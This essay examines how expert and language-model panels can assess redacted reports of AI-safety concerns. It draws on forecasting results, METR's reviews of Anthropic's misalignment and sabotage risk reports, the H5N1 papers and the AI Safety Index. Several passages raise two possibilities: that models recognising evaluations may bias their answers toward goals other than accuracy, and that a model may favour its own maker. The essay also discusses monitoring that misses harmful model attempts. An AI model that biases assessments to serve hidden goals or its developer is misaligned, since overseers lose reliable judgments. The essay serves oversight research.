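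BountyBench started higher because each system had three scores, for finding, exploiting and repairing flaws. A panel that didn't know which system it was judging could still see two of the system's scores when estimating the third. This is encouraging for redaction, because a reporter who can't name a model may still be able to say roughly how it did on a similar test, if the figure is too vague to identify the model.

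Human experts might lose as much as the models did, because people who follow AI also associate much of what they know with the names of systems. They might lose less if they have worked with similar systems and can reason from a description. The experiment can't settle this even for models, because no version described a system's abilities while withholding its name, as a reporter probably would.

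The result is harder to apply to danger. A system's score on a hacking test depends mostly on how good the system is, so a panel can largely predict the score from the system's name. The danger of using an untested model inside a company also depends on who is using it and whether the monitoring works, which a panel can't learn from the model's name. The experiment shows that a panel can lose nearly all its ability to tell cases apart when one kind of fact is removed, while another kind that seems just as relevant adds almost nothing, but it doesn't show that reporters should name their employers.

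### Agreement with human panels

When Lorenz and Fritz repeated SaferAI's pilot, the GPT-5.1 panel differed from human group A by an average of 5.0 percentage points, and the Claude panel by 12.8. The two human groups were 16.6 points apart, so the GPT-5.1 panel was close to group A but must have been at least 11.6 points from group B, and nobody knows which group was right.

The models and the human groups disagreed most about the puzzle that had taken the fastest human team about two hours. The human groups put the gang's chance of success at 30% and 39%, and the models put it at 51% to 61%. Some human experts had pointed out that this puzzle was time-consuming but not especially difficult, which may explain why the models rated it as more alarming.

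Murray and colleagues had already tried simulated experts in their larger cyber study, using five roles played by Claude Sonnet 4.5. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away. Their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower. These differences multiplied, so the human estimates of the total increase in harm were sometimes more than ten times the simulated ones.

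Models don't always underestimate quantities, so organisers can't correct the models' estimates just by raising them. Lorenz and Fritz asked the same questions, including how many groups would carry out such attacks if they had a very capable model. With a baseline of 10, the human experts' median was 30, GPT-5.1's was 27 and Claude Opus 4.1's was 175.

The simulated experts in the cyber study also disagreed with one another less than the human experts did. The human experts allowed for more extreme outcomes as the imagined AI became more capable, but the simulated experts did not. Narrow ranges can distort an estimate of harm as well as the confidence in it. Suppose an attack usually causes $1 million in damage but has a 10% chance of causing $50 million. The average is then $5.9 million. If an expert thinks AI will double the usual damage and gives a range of $1 million to $3 million, the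 implied average falls to about $2 million. Something similar happened in two of the study's nine scenarios, where the simulated experts' figures implied that current AI reduces the harm. The simulated experts also argued that AI tools would hinder attackers, so narrow ranges were only part of the reason.

Some answers were inconsistent. The simulated experts sometimes gave a lower estimate for a harder puzzle, even though the instructions said the imagined AI could also solve all the easier ones.

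### An ambiguous question about ransoms

One disagreement between models and people came from a flaw in the question. According to the cyber study's briefing, 30% of ransomware victims pay, and the average payment among those who pay is $550,000. The briefing then asked for the average ransom across all successful attacks. The human experts started from $550,000, while four of the five simulated experts in each of the two model panels multiplied the two figures and started from $165,000.

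The models' reading fit the literal wording of the question better, but the organisers had meant the amount paid by those who pay. When Lorenz and Fritz made this explicit, every simulated expert's first estimate was within 6% of $550,000.

The mediator's summary made matters worse in the Claude panel. Only one simulated expert had read the question as intended. After seeing that the others' estimates were far lower, that expert wrote "I was an outlier on the high side for ransom" and cut its own from $575,000 to $275,000. Its counterpart in the GPT-5.1 panel kept its estimate and explained that the others were probably answering a different question. Experts on human panels also shift their estimates toward those of a group that has misread the question. A mediator can help prevent this by asking an outlier how they understood the question before circulating a summary.

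The Claude panel's written reasons did not reveal the problem and included only matters such as slightly better identification of valuable data. Lorenz and Fritz found the multiplication in the model's reasoning traces, the working it writes before its answer. An intermediary who sees only the final reasons, from a model or a person, could miss such a mistake, so it is worth asking for the arithmetic too.

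### Forecasts that can be scored

Questions about events whose outcomes will soon be known provide evidence of how good models' probabilities are. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. A score of zero means the teams did equally well, and a negative score means the professionals won.

The bots scored −20.03 in the second quarter of 2025 and −1.25 over 99 questions in spring 2026 (95% interval −4.87 to 2.37). Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports a summer score of −0.26, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The best individuals were still human, and professionals took nine of the top ten places in spring and six in summer. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found that several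 AI systems were about as accurate as superforecasters in that separate comparison, although the human forecasts dated from 2024.

A good bot can now forecast ordinary events about as well as a good team of people, but an organiser gains nothing by filling a panel with whatever models are available. In summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08, far worse than the best ten. In spring, teams of two to ten bots did about equally well, and teams of 30 or more did clearly worse.

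Redacted reports take away some of the bots' advantages. The winning bot in spring ran several news and web searches on each question, and there is little to search for when the report doesn't name the company. A panel also needs conditional verdicts. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that about a year earlier the Forecasting Research Institute found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. The experts Alexander spoke to expected gradual improvement but thought models were still behind the best superforecasters.

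Alexander also points out that the best human and AI forecasters keep underestimating progress in AI. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5% chance of solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, a set of famous math problems, by the end of the year. A panel with the same tendency would underestimate what an unreleased model can do. Language models on the panel won't help if they make the same mistake, even if they forecast as accurately as humans.

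### Five roles are not five experts

Models trained on much of the same text tend to make the same errors, and these shared errors limit how much a panel gains from having more members. Giving one model several roles does little to prevent this. On questions from the larger cyber study, Lorenz and Fritz found that two roles played by the same model differed by an average of 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while the same role played by two different models differed by 4.8. After the mediator's summary, the gap between roles shrank to 0.5 points, while the gap between models shrank only to 4.4.

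An organiser should therefore use several companies' models and count each model as roughly one panellist, however many roles it plays. Even that count overstates the number of independent opinions if the models learned from the same sources. Lorenz and Fritz recommend judging uncertainty by the first-round spread and the disagreement between models, because agreement at the end of a discussion is a poor measure of it.

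### Models judging systems like themselves

Jackson and colleagues raise a deeper objection, which they call circularity. The model that estimates the risk has the same kind of design as the system under assessment. If models in general have a weakness that nobody has noticed, a panel of models may miss it too. As models become more capable and better at recognising evaluations, their answers might also become biased in ways that serve goals other than accuracy.

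A redacted report might concern the company that made the language model on the panel, and that company's training could have left the model too trusting of its practices. Human experts have loyalties too, but an intermediary can ask about them, and they differ from person to person, whereas every copy of a model would have the same loyalty.

The hacking tests are some evidence that a model can judge systems like itself. Models from OpenAI and Anthropic estimated the scores of AI systems, including systems from both companies, with small errors on average. But on CyberGym, the panel made its largest error when the hidden system had outperformed every system the panel had seen. An employee worried about an unreleased model may be describing such a system. A model also has much less reason to be biased, if it can have one, when estimating a test score than when judging whether its maker has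 been reckless.

Organisers can test for favouritism by giving several models the same invented report, changing only the company's name, and checking whether each model's verdict becomes milder when the company is its own maker. Passing this test wouldn't rule out a weakness that all the models share. Because there are so few human experts, Jackson and colleagues don't think circularity is a reason to exclude models altogether, but they call for rigorous validation and human oversight. They add that policymakers may distrust a model's estimate even if it is accurate.

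### Keeping the report private

Sending a redacted report to a hosted model gives a copy to the company that runs the model, which could be the reporter's employer. A bot that searches the web may spread the contents further. The winning Metaculus bot, for example, passed its questions to several outside services. A company may promise in good faith not to keep or read the text, but the reporter would have to rely on that promise.

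The intermediary can avoid this by running an open-weight model, one that anybody can download, on its own computers without web access. In the hacking tests, the open-weight models GLM-5 and Kimi K2.5 did about as well as GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1. But both open-weight models came out after all three benchmarks, so their training data may include some of the answers. They are also too large to run on an ordinary laptop, so a service like Third Opinion would have to run them instead of the reporter.

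### Where models can help now

The ransom question suggests that language models can help test a question's wording, which doesn't require anyone to trust their verdicts. Before the intermediary sends a question to human experts, several models can answer it and explain their reasoning. If their answers fall into two clusters, someone should check whether the split comes from different assessments of the danger or from two readings of the question. Rewriting a sentence at this stage wastes much less effort than discarding experts' answers later, as SaferAI had to do in its pilot.

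Models can also help find out which missing detail matters most. In the case of the employee whose colleagues are using an untested model, the intermediary could write eight hypothetical versions of the report for the panel's models to judge, varying whether the untested model is strong or weak at hacking, whether the monitoring works, and whether the users are few or many. If changing the monitoring moved the average estimate from 5% to 40%, while changing the number of users moved it only from 20% to 24%, the intermediary would ask the reporter about the monitoring first and could leave out the number of users.

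This would show what the models respond to, which may differ from what makes the practice dangerous. Human experts should therefore see the list of details and be able to add to it. The intermediary should also check for nonsense, such as a lower estimate when the monitoring fails, because the simulated experts in the cyber study made similar mistakes.

A local model could also test the redacted report by trying to guess the employer or the team, as an investigator at the company might. A correct guess would show that the redaction had failed, while there was still time to fix it before any expert saw the report. If the guess is wrong, the redaction may still have failed, because a colleague knows things that no model has read.

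If the organisers also want a model's assessment, they should collect the human experts' first estimates before showing them the model's assessment, and publish that assessment separately.

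## Real cases of experts judging with evidence withheld

Third Opinion does not appear to have published any outcomes or the number of questions it has answered. In the closest documented cases, the reviewers signed their names and knew which company or laboratory they were judging. Their task was easier than judging a redacted, anonymous report, but they too had to reach a conclusion with some evidence missing, or with evidence their readers would never see.

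### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic regularly publishes reports assessing the dangers of its own models, with some passages removed. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that catastrophic harm from *misalignment*, meaning models acting on goals their developers didn't intend, was unlikely. The report includes a review of this argument by Claude, the family of models being assessed.

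METR reviewed the argument from outside the company in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers worked only from the company's internal version of the report and described their review as "relatively lightweight". Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and less because of safeguards or training. But they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

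These are separate answers, one about the danger and one about the evidence, and a panel should give both too. An expert may think a practice is probably safe but that the report does little to show it. If the panel passes on only "probably safe", the reporter will think the matter is more settled than it is.

The internal report also contained examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. After seeing them, Jurkovic and colleagues thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, but they still agreed with the overall conclusion. An example with invented numbers shows how both judgments can be right. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model would attempt serious harm and a 2% chance that it would be capable of it, and that monitoring would miss 30% of such attempts. If these are independent, the risk is 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.3, or 0.03%. If the withheld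 examples raise the 30% to 60%, the risk doubles to 0.06%, which is still low. But if the next model has a 50% chance of being capable enough, the same examples raise the risk from 0.75% to 1.5%. A withheld fact that doesn't change the verdict on one model may therefore matter a great deal for the next, so reviewers should give their opinion of each safeguard separately.

A year earlier, METR's reviewers had much fuller access. For their *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), they read Anthropic's report with and without its redactions, saw other internal documents and interviewed key employees. They also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. They agreed with Anthropic that its models Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 posed a low risk of catastrophic sabotage.

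Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the redactions. METR considered what kind of information was missing, whether Anthropic's stated reasons were sound, whether the redactions fairly balanced the company's interests against the public's, and whether any of them mattered to METR's disagreements with the report. The redactions were small and mostly hid technical details of how Anthropic trains its models. Anthropic marked each redaction where it occurred, so readers could tell that it had cut nothing elsewhere.

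METR found that only two kinds of redacted detail were material to its assessment. One was an estimate of how much more computation had gone into Opus 4, and the other was how Opus 4.1 differed from Opus 4. METR thought the company was right to withhold these details but recommended that it summarise them, and the published report now mentions that METR received them. The verdict on Opus 4.1 partly depends on these details, so readers have to trust METR on that part of the verdict, but they know which part it is.

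METR's reviewers called the evidence reasonably complete because there were few places where a little more information could have changed their opinion significantly. A panel can use the same test to decide whether to send the reporter another question.

METR also relied on outside evidence in May 2026, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). METR would probably have disagreed based on the company's original report alone. It agreed because its own tests since the model's release, and the lack of public reports of the model automating any key field, suggested that the model couldn't do this. A panel can't check a redacted report this way unless it knows which model the report describes.

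The same review found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". An intermediary summarising a call with a reporter could easily make the same mistake, for instance by writing "no monitoring" when the reporter had not mentioned monitoring.

In November, METR returned to automated research with extensive private data from Anthropic. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. This sharper finding can't be attributed to better access alone, because the November review covered newer models than the May review and a different danger from the October one.

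### The H5N1 flu papers

In autumn 2011, the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, read two unpublished papers on the bird flu virus H5N1. Research groups led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin had each produced a form of the virus that could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a model for humans. In December, the board recommended that the journals publish the papers without the details that could help someone misuse the research.

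The board had read the full manuscripts, but parts were unclear and the authors had more data. They presented some of it at a World Health Organization (WHO) meeting in February 2012 and then revised their papers. When the board met again in March, it also received unpublished information about the spread of the virus and a classified security briefing.

According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board unanimously recommended publishing Kawaoka's revised paper in full. By 12 votes to 6, it also recommended publishing the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's, after some scientific clarifications. The two sides disagreed about what Fouchier's paper showed as well as about what to do with it:

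| Question | Majority of 12 | Minority of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Could somebody soon use the paper to do harm? | No, because the altered viruses don't appear to be both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air | Yes, because they appear to spread and to be as dangerous as the original virus |
| Would publication help public health? | It may improve surveillance, and withholding the details could damage international cooperation | Perhaps, but probably not soon, and it could distract from more important natural mutations |

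The board also said the paper would need further consideration if the authors added information that would let someone build a virus that was both highly dangerous and airborne. This is similar to a conditional verdict. The condition could soon have mattered, because one board member later wrote that Fouchier had told the meeting about a further relevant result that was not in the manuscript.

That member was Michael Osterholm, who had voted against publishing Fouchier's paper. *NSABB member says officials stacked deck for board's H5N1 decision* (CIDRAP News, 2012) describes a leaked letter in which he accused officials at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) of designing the agenda to produce the result. He wrote that the experts who told the board how easily others could repeat the work were doing similar research themselves. He also complained that nobody from frontline surveillance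 had spoken and that the security briefing was useless, though he said he was not suggesting a sinister motive. Osterholm's research centre publishes CIDRAP News, but Maher's *Bias Accusation Rattles U.S. Biosecurity Board that OK'd Mutant Flu Publications* reports the same central accusation.

NIH official Amy Patterson rejected the charge that the agency had slanted the board's H5N1 agenda. According to CIDRAP News' *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* (2012), she replied that Osterholm had not commented on the draft agenda when he had the chance, that officials who worked on surveillance had attended, and that many members had found the briefing thorough. She also pointed out that the board had been asked to judge the revised papers, which were different documents, rather than to reconsider its December recommendation.

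Neither letter settles whether evidence or pressure explains the change, but judging by the votes, the content of the papers evidently mattered. The board judged both papers at the same meeting, after the same briefing, so if pressure alone had moved its members, they would probably have voted the same way on both. Instead, even Osterholm supported publishing Kawaoka's paper, while a third of the board opposed publishing Fouchier's. A slanted agenda could still have affected the vote on Fouchier's paper, because if four of the majority had switched sides, the result would have been 10 to 8 against publication.

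The board's new position also matched the one the WHO panel took in February, according to MDedge. This agreement is weak support, since the authors had explained their work to both groups.

The lack of a secure channel for sharing the withheld details could also explain the change in votes, even without new evidence about the virus or pressure. In December, the board had hoped that health officials and researchers with a legitimate need could still get the details through such a channel. Participants in later discussions concluded that nobody could set one up quickly, if at all, which made withholding the details more harmful. If publishing a dangerous paper is five times as bad as withholding a safe one, withholding is the better choice when the chance of danger is above 1/6, or about 17%. If the lack of a secure channel makes withholding a safe paper three times as bad as before, that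 threshold rises to 3/(3 + 5), or 37.5%. A member who put the chance of danger at 25% throughout would have voted to withhold in December and to publish in March.

When a panel announces only a recommendation, readers must guess which of these things happened. The board could have asked each member for a probability of misuse, once after reading the revised papers and again after the presentations. If the votes had changed but the probabilities had not, members would have changed their votes because of how they weighed the consequences. If the probabilities had changed only after the presentations, members could have said which new fact persuaded them.

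### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has outside experts grade AI companies about twice a year. For its *AI Safety Index* (2026), seven reviewers graded nine companies in six domains, such as risk assessment and governance. The reviewers worked mainly from public documents, and five of the companies also answered a survey.

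Reviewers grade only the domains they know well, and each decides how to weigh the evidence within a domain. The organisers convert the letter grades to numbers (4 for an A, 0 for an F), average the reviewers' grades for each domain, then average the domains. Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+, and Mistral last with 0.33, an F. The individual grades are confidential, so readers can't see how much the reviewers disagreed.

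Reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing information. On governance, some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that there were no reports of retaliation against whistleblowers there. Suppose three reviewers give a company an F for its silence, and three others give it a C because they know of no incidents. The average is a D, a grade that no reviewer gave and that doesn't show they disagreed about how to interpret silence.

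Reviewers can more reasonably hold silence against these companies than against a reporter, because a company can usually answer a survey without risking its livelihood. But a company may still have an innocent reason for silence, such as different customs about disclosure. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) acknowledged that it scored companies on norms, including information sharing, that are much less prominent in Chinese corporate culture. The 2026 edition gave reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation to help them allow for this.

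Such an index might measure openness instead of safety. The Institute acknowledges that it has difficulty telling poor disclosure from poor practice, and it can't check whether what companies say is true. Information sharing is also one of the six domains, and companies get credit there just for answering the survey. But if one leaves out that domain and averages the published letter grades for the other five, the only change in the ranking is that Alibaba Cloud overtakes Z.ai, whose overall score was just 0.01 higher.

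Disclosure probably matters more within the other domains. The "current harms" grade draws partly on tests that outsiders can run on a company's models, while the "risk assessment" grade depends heavily on what the company reports about its own testing:

| Company | Current harms | Risk assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Z.ai | C− | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | C− | F |
| Meta | D− | D+ |
| xAI | F | D− |

Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud get better grades than Meta where outsiders can test the models, and worse grades where the grading depends on the company's own account. We would expect this pattern if the Index penalised secrecy, but also if the two companies had well-behaved models that they rarely tested for dangerous abilities. The grades can't show which explanation is right.

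The Index also covers a practice much like the one in the running example. OpenAI was the only company to disclose how its external safety testing related to internal use of its models, and it said the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use. The reviewers recommended assessing the risks of internal use beforehand. OpenAI still led the risk assessment domain, so the disclosure doesn't seem to have hurt its rating much. But the companies that didn't disclose this information avoided the criticism, and some of them may have done the same or worse.

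There is a good argument for giving secretive companies low grades anyway. If companies got a neutral grade for silence, one with bad practices could improve its score by publishing less. That argument doesn't apply to redacted reports, because penalising their gaps would pressure the reporter to reveal identifying details without giving the company any new reason to disclose anything.

### Why these cases give no error rate

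One documented case is enough to show that a mistake can happen, and organisers can guard against it without knowing how common it is. Anthropic counted a missing answer as a "no", and the Index's reviewers interpreted the same silence in different ways.

These cases can't show how often reviewers are wrong, because none of them provides the true answers. METR agreed in four of the reviews described above that catastrophic risk was low, and no catastrophe followed. But if the true chance of catastrophe had been 1% in each case, all four would still have passed without one 96% of the time. The H5N1 vote is just as hard to score, since a paper can be dangerous even if no one ever misuses it.

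The published cases are also an unrepresentative sample. Anthropic had the right to veto METR's October 2026 review. It didn't, but if companies sometimes veto reviews, the published ones will be too favourable overall. The H5N1 decision is well documented partly because the board split and one member's protest leaked, whereas panels that reach the wrong answer without a public dispute leave much less to study.

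### Saying what the panel did not see

Other panels could adapt wording from METR's reviews. Jurkovic and colleagues begin by saying what they read, what access they lacked, and that Anthropic could veto or redact the review but made no redactions. Under the later terms for the November review, METR could disclose whether Anthropic had redacted anything and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. Another METR review (2026) lists public and nonpublic evidence under separate headings.

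METR's *Frontier Risk Report* (2026), which covers four companies, states in one sentence that, except where it notes otherwise, "there was no additional redacted information that was important to our conclusions". For an earlier report, METR's Lucas Sato described the missing material without revealing it, listing the kinds of detail left out, such as longer extracts from a model's reasoning. Sato also confirmed that the cuts hadn't affected METR's conclusions or tone.

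However, METR could give these assurances because its reviewers had read the missing material. A panel that has seen only a redacted report can't say that the redactions don't matter. It can say which facts would change its verdict, and it can explain why they are missing. For the employee whose colleagues are using an untested model, the statement might read:

> The panel read a one-page description by an employee it cannot identify. It does not know the company, the model's abilities, the safeguards or the number of users. The employee withheld these to protect a trade secret and avoid identification, so the panel draws no conclusion from the omissions. It puts the chance of an unauthorised break-in within twelve months at 30% if the model is good at hacking and nobody monitors it, and at 1% otherwise. It thinks that combination is 20% likely, so the overall chance is 6.8%. These figures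 assume a model no more capable than the best ones on public sale in December 2026.

If the employee forwards the verdict to a regulator, they should include the whole statement. The "6.8%" is an average over companies that the panel couldn't tell apart, but on its own it sounds like a finding about one company.

A statement about what was withheld can also identify the reporter. "The employee withheld the number of users" is harmless, but "the employee withheld the name of the hospital testing the model" lets the company narrow its search to people who knew about that test. The intermediary should therefore check the description of what is missing as carefully as the report itself.
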